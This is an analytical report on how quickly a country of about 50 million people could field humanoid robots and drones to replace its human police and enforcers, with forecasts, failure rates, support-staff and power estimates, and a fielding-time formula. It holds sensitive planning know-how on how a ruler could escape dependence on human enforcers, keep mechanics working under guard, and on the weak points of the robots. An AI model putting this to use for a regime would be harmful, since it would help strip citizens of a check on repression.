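Lee and Todd disagree about **demand**. Todd expects robots to cost under a dollar an hour to run, which would open billions of jobs to them. Lee expects early robots to break down often, so a simpler machine with a human helper would be cheaper for most jobs. A government doesn't need police robots to be profitable, so it could order them before the customers Lee describes would. But the example country's order of 75,000 robots would be fairly small, enough to pay for a factory or two but not to transform the industry. Output would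 reach the millions only if other buyers wanted robots too, probably for factory and warehouse work, so production could already be growing quickly by the time robots can make arrests.

Using robots to build robots would not speed up production much at first. Making 10 million robots a year would take at most 120,000 factory workers. Robots could do those jobs, using little more than 1 percent of a year's output, but so could people. Robots would help more with building work through the night, and later when the industry grew too large for the human workforce. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. Denain and Rivière agree that robot labour would shorten their timelines, but only after the first few waves of production.

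AI management is the hardest to judge, since nobody has tried it. AI could design gearboxes that are easier to make, plan a plant in days and find the causes of faults sooner, but factories would still have to wait for their grinding machines to be built. Todd guesses that superintelligence would make growth 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the past. The fastest wartime doubling time was a little over five months, so output would double in somewhere between just over two weeks and about two and a half months. That range is too wide to plan with, and doubling in two weeks would need factories that start work within days.

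### What one country could get

All these forecasts cover the whole world, but a government can use only the machines it makes or that others agree to sell it. Nearly all humanoids come from China, and parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much, according to RUSI.

Suppliers may also fail to deliver the machines a rich government orders. RUSI reports that by mid-2026 suppliers had delivered fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under a Pentagon drone programme. Ukraine, which is much poorer, built around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025, partly because it needed them at once and accepted whatever worked.

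The example country has about 0.6 percent of the world's people. The table shows how many machines it would get each year if buyers shared output by population, and how many if it paid enough to get five times its share.

| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | World | Example country, equal share | Example country, five times its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids, clearly achievable | 1.5 to 3 million | 9,000 to 18,000 | 45,000 to 90,000 |
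| Humanoids, plausible | 5 to 10 million | 30,000 to 60,000 | 150,000 to 300,000 |
| Quadrupeds, central estimate | 8 to 15 million | 48,000 to 90,000 | 240,000 to 450,000 |
| Drones, clearly achievable | 100 to 200 million | 600,000 to 1.2 million | 3 to 6 million |

With an equal share of the lower forecast, a year's deliveries would be at most a quarter of the 75,000 robots needed for ordinary policing. Five times that share would be roughly enough. The government would probably also have to bid against the country's own businesses for the same machines.

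China's government could stop exporting robots, or it could offer them to a friendly ruler on credit, much as Chinese banks lent Ecuador the money for its cameras. That ruler would then depend on Beijing for spare parts instead of on soldiers at home.

China may be able to make far more drones than it does now. RUSI mentions a widely cited estimate that its civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year if ordered to, about 60 times the world's total drone output in 2025. Denain and Rivière think even the whole world would struggle to reach a billion by the end of 2030. The estimate may describe what Chinese factories could do after several years of conversion, but it should not count as existing capacity.

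A country with a car industry could convert a plant to build robots in 6 to 10 months, and the workers would already know about motors, wiring and assembly. It would still have to import most of the reducers and magnets. Building 75,000 humanoids would take about 450,000 planetary and 300,000 cycloidal reducers, 15 percent of what the world makes of each in a year. The government could stockpile them before an embargo, but an order that large would be hard to hide because few companies make these parts and their other customers would notice the shortage.

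## What does it take to deliver, repair and power the machines?

Before a robot can patrol, somebody has to test it, ship it, install a charger, map the streets where it will work, connect it to the police's computers and train people to supervise it. Once in service, it needs charging every few hours and a mechanic every few days or weeks. This work determines how many of the robots a government buys are on the street at any moment. The people who do it can refuse, just as police and soldiers can.

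### From the factory gate to the first patrol

The table lists the steps for the 75,000 robots that could at best replace the example country's ordinary police. The last column gives rough estimates of the work, calculated from assumed rates.

| Step | Evidence on time or cost | Work for 75,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Thousands of hours for the Hangzhou traffic robots | Up to a year, to include every season |
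| Transport | Ordinary freight | About 2,300 lorry loads of 33 robots |
| Depots and chargers | No published time | 2,500 police stations with 30 robots each, and two electricians for a week at each |
| Set-up on site | One maker charges $20,000 to $25,000 per robot | About 8,500 people for a year |
| Links to police systems | No published time | One national system, or one for each force |
| Training supervisors | No published time | 15,000 people, if each desk covers ten posts |

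SUPCON says it tested its traffic robots for thousands of hours in tourist areas, school zones, rush-hour traffic and bad weather, according to Reuters. Fifteen robots working 8.5 hours a day would together log 3,000 hours in less than four weeks. But strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can still affect their cameras and radar, and a government can't test how its robots handle winter conditions until the season arrives.

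Robots that work near people in factories also need proof that they stop safely. A robot arm can cut its own power, but a humanoid that did this would fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that comes to a balanced standstill instead, but does not yet give the chance of a dangerous failure in the whole system. Agility's humanoid, Digit, must still work in partly separated areas for safety reasons, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. A ruler could skip certification and accept that some robots will injure bystanders.

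Agility charges $20,000 to deploy each Digit it sells and $25,000 for each one it rents out, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). If an hour of skilled work costs $100, the lower fee would pay for 200 hours per robot, or 15 million hours for the whole force. The work would probably take fewer hours than that, because the fee probably also covers equipment and profit, and a team that has set up fifty police stations should be much faster at the next one.

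The first site usually takes longest. AgiBot's staff expected an easy job when they put its G2 robots into a tablet factory in December 2025, but they had to fix dozens of problems with software, hardware and communications, according to Yicai's *人形机器人的寿命短板* (2026). The G2 has since worked 140 hours without a break on the tablet manufacturer's production line, with a 99.9 percent success rate, according to IIoT World.

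Robots can need new training when they move to a new place. A Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse had to learn every new product separately, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). A patrol robot that needed training for each new type of door or barrier would spread slowly from one city to the next. Robotaxis had a similar problem. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco only in 2024. Permits explain part of that gap, though, and later cities followed within months.

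Connecting the robots to police computer systems could also take a long time. AiMOGA, a Chinese company that hopes to sell police robots abroad, expects this to be harder than exporting a car, because the robots must work with local police systems, obtain certificates and comply with data protection rules. A ruler can waive the rules, but the robots would still have to be connected to the police systems. Police in one of Shanghai's richest districts were still trying to connect their cameras 11 years after the government ordered it.

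Money could run short before labour does. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs cites Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, as saying that only about $20 of every $100 spent on deploying robots pays for the machine. Most of the rest goes on systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment. Agility's prices suggest a larger share for the machine. A $200,000 robot with a $20,000 deployment fee and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance costs $400,000 over five years, so the robot is half the total, not counting what customers spend on their own buildings.

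Nobody has experience with a humanoid fleet of this size. Most orders are still for one or two robots, according to a Bain consultant cited in Realtid's *Trots bakåtvolter och kung fu*. Agility expects to deploy about 800 of its next model in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. A government that needed 75,000 could move faster than a company that has to find customers, but it would have to learn as it went.

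### Batteries that last two to four hours

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a battery of less than 2 kilowatt-hours, according to the market research firm TrendForce, cited in DonanımHaber's *İnsansı robotların katı hal batarya talebi ciddi ölçüde artacak*. UBTECH gave the same running time for full-size humanoids in response to criticism of the battery in its new U1, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026).

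Makers can shorten the charging time, swap batteries or rotate robots:

| Robot | Method | Claimed performance | Possible hours on post per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 | Charging dock | Two minutes of work per minute of charging | 16 |
| Digit 5 | Fast charging | 90 minutes of work after 9 minutes of charging | Over 20 |
| Walker S2 | Robot swaps its own battery | Swap takes three minutes | Over 23 |
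| Figure 03 | Robots take turns | Three to four hours of work between charges | Not published |

The Digit figures come from Fakti's *The Digit 5 humanoid robot can work for more than 20 hours*. The first customers will not get Digit 5 until the first half of 2027, so its 20 hours are a company forecast. UBTECH's Walker S2 runs for about two hours walking or four hours standing on each battery, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robot swaps its own battery to work 24/7*. Its 23 hours are what remains of a day after the battery swaps.

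Figure AI tested the rotation in May 2026 in a live broadcast of about 200 hours, and its robots sorted nearly 250,000 parcels, according to Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü*. The test shows that a group of robots can keep one indoor job going for more than a week. The article doesn't give the number of robots used, which a police force would need to know.

Lithium batteries also wear out, typically losing about a fifth of their capacity after 1,000 to 2,000 full charges. A robot that works 12 hours a day on a three-hour battery uses four charges a day, or 1,460 a year, so it needs a new battery every 8 to 16 months. At that rate, 75,000 robots would need between 55,000 and 110,000 batteries a year. Fast charging might shorten battery life, and neither Agility nor its battery supplier has said how many charges the new battery can take, according to iXBT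 Live's *Agility Robotics оснащает своего робота новыми аккумуляторами*.

### How often robots break down

No humanoid maker has published its robots' average time between failures, according to the market blog New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). The best public record comes from Figure 02, an earlier Figure AI robot that loaded metal parts at BMW's plant in South Carolina. It logged 1,250 hours over about ten months, according to Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026), or eleven months, according to New Market Pitch.

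Figure 02 worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*. One robot working every such shift for ten months would have logged about 2,200 hours, so Figure 02's 1,250 hours were a little under 60 percent of that. That percentage is a poor measure of availability, because Figure probably spent some of those months preparing, and if several robots shared the hours, each worked much less. A patrol robot on post for 3,500 hours a year would pass 1,250 hours in a little over four months.

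Digit robots have worked a total of more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to Crowe. A force with 30,000 robots on post would match that total in a little over two hours. A dangerous fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours may never have happened to a Digit, but it would happen about seven times a day in this force.

Laboratory tests are usually much shorter than a police shift. *Habilis-β* (2026), which measures how long a robot can run without human help, typically uses one-hour runs. *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games*, a 2026 paper about a robot that plays tabletop games, found that small hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about five and a half hours of continuous work, an increase that a one-hour test would miss. Of 20 failures, 11 came from hardware, such as a grip that didn't close the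 same way each time, and nine came from errors in perception or reasoning.

In a longer test by Figure AI, a Figure 03 walked 560 kilometres on a treadmill in nine days while drawing power from a cable. That is about five weeks of daily patrols if an officer on foot covers 15 kilometres a shift, but the test had no rain, kerbs or people pushing the robot. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) lists worn joints, cable fatigue and failing seals as limits on long-term use. It also lists people leaning on a robot, grabbing it or bumping into it, which people on a hostile street would do on purpose.

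The **hands** wear out first. A warehouse robot picks things up 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, according to Dong Qinpeng of the Chinese robot maker Geek+, but even leading makers' hands last only 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, or one to two months. Another company told Yicai that some hands broke after lifting 5-kilogram objects about 50 times. The hands' maker called this an isolated case and said its own tests under load had reached a million. The Chinese carmaker XPeng tried its humanoid in its own factory and also found that hands wore out in a month, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Milestone Tracker (2026)* (2026).

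A patrol robot would use its hands far less often. At 100 grasps a day, a hand that survives 300,000 grasps would last eight years. But a struggling person pulls and twists, so a hand could survive far fewer arrests than grasps of a box. Two-fingered grippers hardly wear out, according to Dong, but they can only do simple jobs.

### How many people it takes to rescue stuck robots

Many failures don't damage the robot, but a person still has to sort them out, usually from a distance. The robot may drop something, misunderstand an order or get stuck at a door. Suppose a robot on post does one thing a minute that could go wrong, and each failure takes a supervisor five minutes. Robots at the example country's 30,000 posts would then have 43.2 million chances to fail every day.

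| Success rate | Failures per day | Supervisors on the payroll |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 43,200 | 750 |
| 99% | 432,000 | 7,500 |
| 90% | 4.3 million | 75,000 |

Robots that do 90 percent of the work without help need half as many people as the police force they replace. Xiaomi's robots were at about that level in its car factory, where two of them did 90 percent of a job in three hours and people had to help with the rest, according to Realtid. Wan Bin, an executive at the robot maker Keenon, says that getting a robot to do 50 or even 80 percent of a task is fairly easy, but reaching 99.9 percent is a real test of engineering. AgiBot's G2 has reportedly reached 99.9 percent, but on a production line, where the work repeats and nobody tries to confuse the robot.

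### Availability depends on how long repairs take

The availability of a fleet depends on how long robots run between failures and how long each repair keeps them off the street:

**availability = days between failures ÷ (days between failures + days out of service)**

The table assumes that a working robot spends 12 hours a day on post.

| Hours on post between failures | Availability if repairs take two days | Availability if repairs take ten days |
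|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68% | 29% |
| 200 | 89% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 89% |

To reach the 80 percent availability assumed so far, a patrol robot must run for about 100 hours on post between failures if a repair takes two days, and 480 hours if it takes ten days. A two-day repair is realistic only if a nearby workshop has the right part in stock. According to *Introducing M* (2026), field studies of social robots, used in schools and care homes for example, rarely had remote maintenance, so faults required a visit. A country that imports its gearboxes may wait weeks for one unless it keeps a large stock.

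Armies with decades of experience maintaining machines often miss their own readiness targets. The US Army generally wants 90 percent of its ground vehicles ready for use. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that only about 55 percent of F-35 fighter jets were fit for at least one of their missions, partly because repair depots had fallen behind. A patrol robot is far simpler than a fighter jet, but robots could also sit unrepaired if a government buys them faster than it builds workshops.

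### When new machines only replace old ones

Agility assumes a Digit robot lasts five years. Figure AI retired its Figure 02 robots by the end of September 2026, about two years after presenting the model, because the newer Figure 03 had replaced it. Most of the remaining robots went to a foundry in Finland for recycling because their special parts were hard to take apart, according to Yeniçağ. While designs improve this quickly, a robot can become obsolete before it wears out, and its spare parts may no longer be available.

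| How long a robot lasts | Replacements a year for 75,000 robots | Replacements a year for 1 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 37,500 | 500,000 |
| 3 years | 25,000 | 333,000 |
| 5 years | 15,000 | 200,000 |

If robots last three years, a fleet of a million needs about 333,000 new machines a year to stay the same size. That is six times the number of humanoids that makers worldwide were on course to ship in 2026.

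A fleet may also never reach its target size if its robots don't last long enough. With an equal share of the lower forecast for 2030, the example country would receive 9,000 to 18,000 humanoids a year. If each lasts three years and deliveries stay at that level, the fleet stops growing at 27,000 to 54,000, short of the government's target of 75,000.

Replacing lost robots takes a smaller share of production while output is growing fast. If output doubles every year and robots last three years, only an eighth of new robots are replacements, because the robots retiring this year were built when output was an eighth as large. If output doubles every two years, the share is about a third. When growth stops, replacements rise to take up all of production within three years, at a time when a government would like to cut its orders.

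Unrest would add to these losses. If crowds destroyed 30 robots a day across the country, the government would lose about 11,000 a year, or 15 percent of a force of 75,000. It would have to replace these as well as the 15,000 that would wear out each year if robots lasted five years.

### The people behind the machines

Military writers call the people who fight the "tooth" and those who support them the "tail". Peter Layton's article in Small Wars Journal cites a forecast by Major General Mick Ryan that a battlegroup of 1,200 soldiers could shrink to between 250 and 300 by 2030, with several thousand robots. Layton expects such a force may become "very tail heavy" because it would need so many technicians.

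Air forces already depend on machines in this way. Nussbaum (2015), in *Changing the Tooth-to-Tail Ratio*, gives the US Air Force a ratio of 14 support staff for each active-duty fighter, meaning mainly pilots, gunners and rescue crews. She puts the ratio for the whole force, including reserves and civilians, at 60 to 1, but her own figures of about 603,000 support staff and 28,300 fighters give 21 to 1. Even that ratio is a poor guide to how many support staff patrol robots would need, because it includes people who run airfields, hospitals and offices.

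Drones are a closer comparison, and they came up in a 2013 online discussion of killer robots. One participant tried to estimate how many people a tyrant would need to build and maintain a robot army in the United States. The participant added Microsoft's 97,811 employees to Boeing's 171,700, doubled the total to cover maintenance and logistics, and divided it by the 120 million Americans fit for military service, which gave 0.44 percent.

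One participant objected that the real armed forces have only a few million members, so the share was far too low. Another pointed out that a Predator drone needed 168 support staff and an F-16 fighter only about 100. A third replied that the 168 people kept a Predator in the air for 24 hours, while the 100 supported a single F-16 mission, which probably lasts less than four hours. The drone therefore needed seven people per hour in the air, and the fighter at least 25.

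The third participant was right about flying hours, which matter most for surveillance. But filling one position in the air around the clock took 168 people, about 34 times the five officers who fill a police post. Many of those 168 people analysed the pictures, which software can increasingly do, and a small police drone needs far fewer mechanics than a Predator.

The number of technicians needed depends on how many robots there are and how often they fail. If a patrol robot needs an hour of routine servicing a week and four hours of a technician's time for each repair, one that spends 3,500 hours a year on post and fails every 200 hours would need 122 hours of work a year. A technician who works 1,760 hours a year could look after about 14 such robots.

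| Hours on post between failures | Robots per technician | Technicians for 75,000 robots | Technicians for 500,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 14,100 | 94,300 |
| 200 | 14 | 5,200 | 34,700 |
| 1,000 | 27 | 2,800 | 18,800 |

Scaled down from the American population of the time to 50 million, the 2013 guess comes to about 85,000 people. That matches only the estimate for the largest force with the least reliable robots, though the guess also included the people who build the machines. The 2,800 to 14,100 technicians equal 2 to 9 percent of the 150,000 police to be replaced.

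Agility's prices point to the upper end of this range. If half of the $36,000 a year per robot for software and maintenance paid for technicians who cost $100,000 a year each, a fleet of 75,000 robots would need 13,500 technicians. That total excludes supervisors, lorry drivers, network engineers and spare-parts warehouse staff.

Robots could do some of the support work. A US Air Force maintenance supervisor told Nussbaum that a system that fetched parts and tools could raise productivity on the flight line by 15 to 20 percent, which would reduce the number of mechanics needed by at most a sixth. Repairs are harder to automate. In January 2026, a person still had to change a Walker robot's limb when it switched tasks, according to Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026).

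### What happens if the mechanics stop work

In Bangladesh, the army's refusal brought down the government within a day. A mechanics' strike would work more slowly, because the robots keep going until they fail. If failures come at random and nobody repairs anything, the share of robots still working falls like this:

| Hours on post between failures | After one week | After two weeks | After 30 days |
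|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19% | 3% | Almost none |
| 200 | 66% | 43% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 85% | 70% |

With robots as unreliable as those in the first row, the mechanics could stop the police force in a week. With the most reliable robots, the ruler would have months to arrest the organisers, hire replacements or bring in foreign technicians. More reliable robots therefore reduce the mechanics' power as well as the number of mechanics needed.

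One participant in the 2013 discussion suggested that a ruler could use the robots to force the mechanics to work. Another answered that nobody would launch drones against their own base, and that sending them from the next base would start a civil war within the armed forces. That objection holds for aircraft that need a crew for every flight, but it is weaker for patrol robots, which could guard a workshop for days before they needed repairs. Mechanics under guard could still do bad work on purpose. If robots fail every 200 hours anyway, a cable deliberately left loose would be hard to tell from one loosened by wear.

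### How much electricity the robots need

TrendForce's battery figures allow a rough estimate of how much power humanoid robots use. Unitree's H1 has a 0.864-kilowatt-hour battery that lasts less than four hours while the robot stands still, so it uses at least 0.22 kilowatts. Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 empties a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery in about two hours of movement, so it uses about 1.15 kilowatts, almost four times Todd's figure for Optimus.

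A robot that spends 12 hours a day on post, half standing and half moving, would use about 8.2 kilowatt-hours a day. Averaged over 24 hours, with some loss in charging, that is about 0.4 kilowatts. At a slightly cautious 0.5 kilowatts each, a million robots would need 0.5 gigawatts, or 4.4 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year. The table compares this with rounded figures for three countries of roughly 50 million people.

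| Country | Electricity used per year | Share for 75,000 robots | Share for 1 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | About 250 terawatt-hours | 0.1% | 2% |
| Colombia | About 80 terawatt-hours | 0.4% | 6% |
| Kenya | About 13 terawatt-hours | 2.5% | 34% |

A million robots would barely increase a rich country's electricity use. Almost any country could afford the electricity to replace its ordinary police with robots. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering 75,000 robots costs about $50 million a year, less than 2 percent of a $3 billion police payroll. But in a country like Kenya, a million robots would raise electricity use by a third, and power stations take years to build.

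### Chargers, weak grids and blackouts

A country could have enough electricity for its police robots while a particular station lacked the connection to charge them all at once. Thirty Figure 03 robots, each charging at up to 2 kilowatts, would together draw up to 60 kilowatts, about as much as one rapid car charger. A city station can usually get such a connection, but a small rural transformer often supplies only 25 to 50 kilowatts for all its customers. A station on one of these would have to charge its robots in turns or wait for the power company to upgrade the connection.

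Fast charging raises peak power demand. If nine minutes of charging gives a robot 90 minutes of work, the charger has to supply about ten times as much power as the robot uses while working, or roughly 7 kilowatts. If all 75,000 robots plugged in at once after a large operation, they would draw about 525 megawatts, 14 times their average. Software can stagger the charging, but some robots would then return to the street later.

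During a **blackout**, the robots can run for two to four hours on their batteries, plus any charged spares. A station with 30 robots would need about 360 kilowatt-hours a day, and a generator would burn roughly 110 litres of diesel to produce that. The whole force would need about 270,000 litres a day, enough to fill nine large tankers. That isn't much fuel, but drivers would have to deliver it to 2,500 stations.

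Electricity workers are therefore part of the support tail too, and a ruler might want to replace some of them. In April 2026, the Chinese power company State Grid announced plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to maintain the grid and inspect substations, according to Khaleej Times' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026). State media said each machine would save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour costs.

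### Mobile networks and remote computing

Autonomous robots need to send little more than their position and an occasional alarm, but remotely controlled robots need to send live video. People have steered some of the most impressive humanoid demonstrations, according to Understanding AI. If each remotely controlled robot sent 10 megabits per second from several cameras, 30,000 of them nationwide would send 300 gigabits per second, which a modern network can carry on its main cables. But 200 robots facing one crowd would send 2 gigabits per second through a few mobile masts, while thousands of people were also filming and posting.

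The ruler could give the robots priority, reserve a frequency for them or build a separate network. Any of these would also help if the ruler wanted to cut off the public's mobile internet, as Hasina's government did for days during the protests of July 2024. Robots that used the public network would be cut off too.

A robot can stop almost at once when it loses its connection. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes tests in which a humanoid's link was broken in four ways, such as switching off the access point or disconnecting the antenna, three times each. The humanoid was standing still within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Factories want this behavior, but on a street it would let anyone with a strong enough jammer stop a whole line of robots. A ruler could buy robots that keep operating without a connection, but they would need software good enough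 to act alone, and he couldn't call them back until the link returned.

Remote **computing** creates a similar weakness. If the robots' AI ran in a data centre, and one 1-kilowatt chip could serve two robots, 30,000 robots on post would need 15,000 chips. With cooling, these would draw about 20 megawatts, more than half as much as the robots themselves. Putting the chips inside the robots would remove the need for a connection, but each robot would use an extra half a kilowatt, cutting its run time per charge by about 40 percent. The makers would probably keep balance and walking on board and send harder decisions to the data centre. The data centre's staff could then disable the force in minutes, whereas the mechanics would need weeks to do so.

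## How long would it take to field enough for a whole country?

If world output of humanoid robots doubled every nine months, a country of 50 million people that obtained a tenth of them would need about two years to collect enough to replace a core force that protects the regime, a little under four years for its ordinary police, and nearly six for a million enforcers. All three estimates come from one formula and assume the robots can do the job, which no robot on sale today can do.

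### The formula

Suppose that factories around the world are building P robots a year on the day the count starts, and that output doubles every d years. After t years they are building P × 2^(t/d) a year. A country that gets a share s of them is then receiving s × P × 2^(t/d) a year. Adding up those deliveries from the start gives the total:

**robots received = (s × P × d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)**

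The natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, is about 0.693. It converts a doubling time into continuous growth, because output that doubles every d years is growing at a rate of ln 2 ÷ d a year at every moment. If the country needs N robots, setting the total equal to N and solving for t gives:

**t = d × log₂(1 + N × ln 2 ÷ (s × P × d))**

The base-2 logarithm, log₂, is the number of doublings that turn 1 into a given number. The product s × P × d is what the country would receive in one doubling time if output stayed constant. The formula uses the ratio of the order to that amount to find how many doublings are needed to fill the order, then multiplies by the length of a doubling. In a spreadsheet, with numbers in place of the letters, it is =d\*LOG(1+N\*LN(2)/(s\*P\*d),2).

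Physicists have long used the same equation to estimate how soon a fuel will run out. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) calculates that R tons would last (1/k) × ln(kR/r₀ + 1) years if people now burned r₀ tons a year and consumption grew at a constant rate k. This becomes the formula above when R is the number of robots needed, r₀ is s × P and k is ln 2 ÷ d. Bartlett (1998) acknowledged that R. T. Robiscoe had published the equation before him, in 1973.

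### The base case

The base case uses these inputs:

| Input | Base value | Section that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcers to replace | 25,000, 150,000 or 1,000,000 | How many human enforcers does a state use? |
| Replacement ratio | 1 robot per enforcer | How many machines would take the place of one enforcer? |
| World output (P) | 50,000 humanoids a year | How many robots and drones are built today? |
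| Doubling time (d) | 0.75 years | How fast could output grow if a government made it a priority? |
| Country's share (s) | 10% | How fast could output grow if a government made it a priority? |
| Losses and delay before duty | None at first | What does it take to deliver, repair and power the machines? |

The number of robots needed (N) is the number of enforcers times the replacement ratio, which is 150,000 for ordinary policing. If production starts at 50,000 robots a year (P) and doubles every 0.75 years (d), and a tenth of it (s) is available for policing, fielding them takes d × log₂(1 + 0.693N / (s × P × d)) = 0.75 × log₂(28.7) = 3.6 years. The core force takes 1.9 years and contested territory takes 5.7. If output stayed at 50,000 a year, the police alone would take 30 years.

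World output was about 50,000 robots a year in the middle of 2026. Counting from then, the country would have enough for the core in mid-2028, for the police in early 2030 and for contested territory in early 2032. The section "Could a ruler get by with far fewer machines?" discusses whether the core would be enough to keep a ruler in power.

The robots themselves would be fairly cheap. The average humanoid sold for $29,600 in the first half of 2026, down from $37,000, according to data from the research firm IDC in Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026). At that price, buying a tenth of world output would cost about $150 million a year at first, and 150,000 robots would cost $4.4 billion, about as much as the officers they replace earn in a year and a half. A robot strong enough for police work would probably cost several times as much.

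### Whether the parts would exist

The formula lets output double forever, so each result needs checking against what factories could build. The most likely bottleneck is planetary reducers, since each humanoid needs six and the world now makes about 3 million a year.

| Target | Years | World output of humanoids by then | Planetary reducers needed, compared with present output |
|---|---|---|---|
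| Core, 25,000 | 1.9 | 280,000 a year | 0.6 times |
| Ordinary policing, 150,000 | 3.6 | 1.4 million a year | 2.9 times |
| Contested territory, 1,000,000 | 5.7 | 9.3 million a year | 19 times |

Present reducer output is enough for the core. The growth in output that Denain and Rivière already expect by 2030 would be enough for the police, though it would leave few reducers for factory arms and robot dogs. Contested territory would need the 10- to 30-fold expansion that they consider plausible only if demand surges.

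If world output instead stopped growing at 3 million humanoids a year, the top of the range that they call clearly achievable by the end of 2030, it would reach that level after 4.4 years. The country would have received about 320,000 robots by then. The other 680,000 would arrive at 300,000 a year, so fielding enough for contested territory would take 6.7 years instead of 5.7. If output levelled off at 1.5 million a year, it would take 9.3 years. Fielding enough for policing would still take 3.6 years in both cases, because the country would have the 150,000 robots it needs before growth stopped.

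### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes only one thing from the base case. The last column assumes world output stops growing once it reaches 3 million a year.

| Change | Core | Ordinary policing | Contested territory | Contested territory, output capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.9 years | 3.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Half a robot per enforcer | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
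| Three robots per enforcer | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 13.4 |
| 2% share | 3.4 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 100% share | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Output doubles every 6 months | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Output doubles every 18 months | 2.6 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| World output already 5 million a year at the start | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.1 | – |
| A fifth of the robots wear out each year | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Six months from delivery to duty | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 7.2 |

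Two of the results for ordinary policing also depend on output passing 3 million a year. If output is capped at that level, the 2 percent share takes 5.9 years instead of 5.3, and fielding three robots per enforcer takes 4.9 years instead of 4.8.

The time needed depends most on how large the robot industry is at the start. If factories are already making 5 million humanoids a year, a tenth of that output would replace the ordinary police in about three months. At the base rate of growth, the industry would take five years to reach that size.

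For a given starting point, the doubling time matters more than anything else. Halving the country's share, halving the starting output or doubling the number of robots needed adds at most one doubling, or nine months. A tenfold error in any of them adds about two and a half years. Making the doubling time twice as long adds 2.2 years for the police and more than four years for contested territory. The share looks just as important in the table only because the table varies it much more than the doubling time, from 2 to 100 percent.

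Because output is growing, uncertainty about its present level also changes the estimate fairly little. Counts for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 humanoids, reported by TechNode (2026), to more than 30,000, which ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) attributes to a Chinese industry alliance and which covers Chinese makers alone. Doubling these counts gives about 38,000 to 60,000 a year. Fielding enough for the police would take 3.9 years starting from the lower figure and 3.4 years from the higher.

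Several inputs can also be wrong at the same time. With half a robot per enforcer and output doubling every six months, fielding enough robots to replace the police takes 2.2 years. With three robots per enforcer, a 2 percent share and output doubling every 18 months, it takes 11.6 years.

### What market forecasts imply

Market researchers expect slower growth than the base case assumes. The table converts their forecasts into doubling times, starting from 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and uses each to estimate how long it would take to field enough to replace the ordinary police.

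| Forecast of yearly output | Doubling time it implies | Years to replace the police |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 9 months | 3.6 |
| 750,000 in 2030 (IDC's latest) | 12 months | 4.4 |
| About 500,000 in 2030 (IDC in April, and a projection in TechNode) | 14 months | 5.0 |
| 700,000 in 2035 (Wang) | 28 months | 7.8 |

In April, IDC (2026) forecast just over 510,000 shipments for 2030, and it raised that by half within months, Yeniçağ reports. The market analyst Marco Wang is the most sceptical. He expects the market to take off only after 2032, citing immature AI, scarce training data, hardware that doesn't last and missing safety standards. His figure of 700,000 counts only robots for real-world applications, whereas most of the 50,000 shipped in 2026 perform for audiences, greet visitors or collect data. He therefore expects faster growth in working robots than the table suggests.

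Forecasts have been too low so far. Morgan Stanley predicted 14,000 units at the start of 2026 and had more than doubled that figure by the end of June, according to a report on the website of the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The bank expects shipments in China to reach 446,000 a year by 2030. These forecasts assume ordinary demand, and a government that paid for new factories could beat them. But the government of a country of 50 million people can't set the pace of a world industry by itself, so a doubling time of about a year may be a safer guess than nine months. At that rate, replacing the ordinary police would take about four and a half years.

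### Wear and the wait before duty

Losing a fifth of its robots every year delays a fleet only slightly in reaching its target. Raising N by the yearly loss rate times d ÷ ln 2 gives the approximate number of robots the country must receive. With a loss of 20 percent a year and a doubling time of 0.75 years, the increase is 22 percent, so the country must receive about 183,000 robots to have 150,000 in service. Factories are delivering so fast by then that the extra robots take only two more months.

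Losses matter far more once annual deliveries stop growing. If each robot lasts three years, a country that receives 300,000 a year can never have more than 900,000, which is too few for a state that needs a million.

The six months from delivery to duty is an assumption, since nobody has fielded a police fleet of humanoids. This delay adds six months to the total however fast factories grow. With the losses and the delay included, the three targets take 2.5, 4.3 and 6.4 years, and contested territory takes 9.5 years if output is capped.

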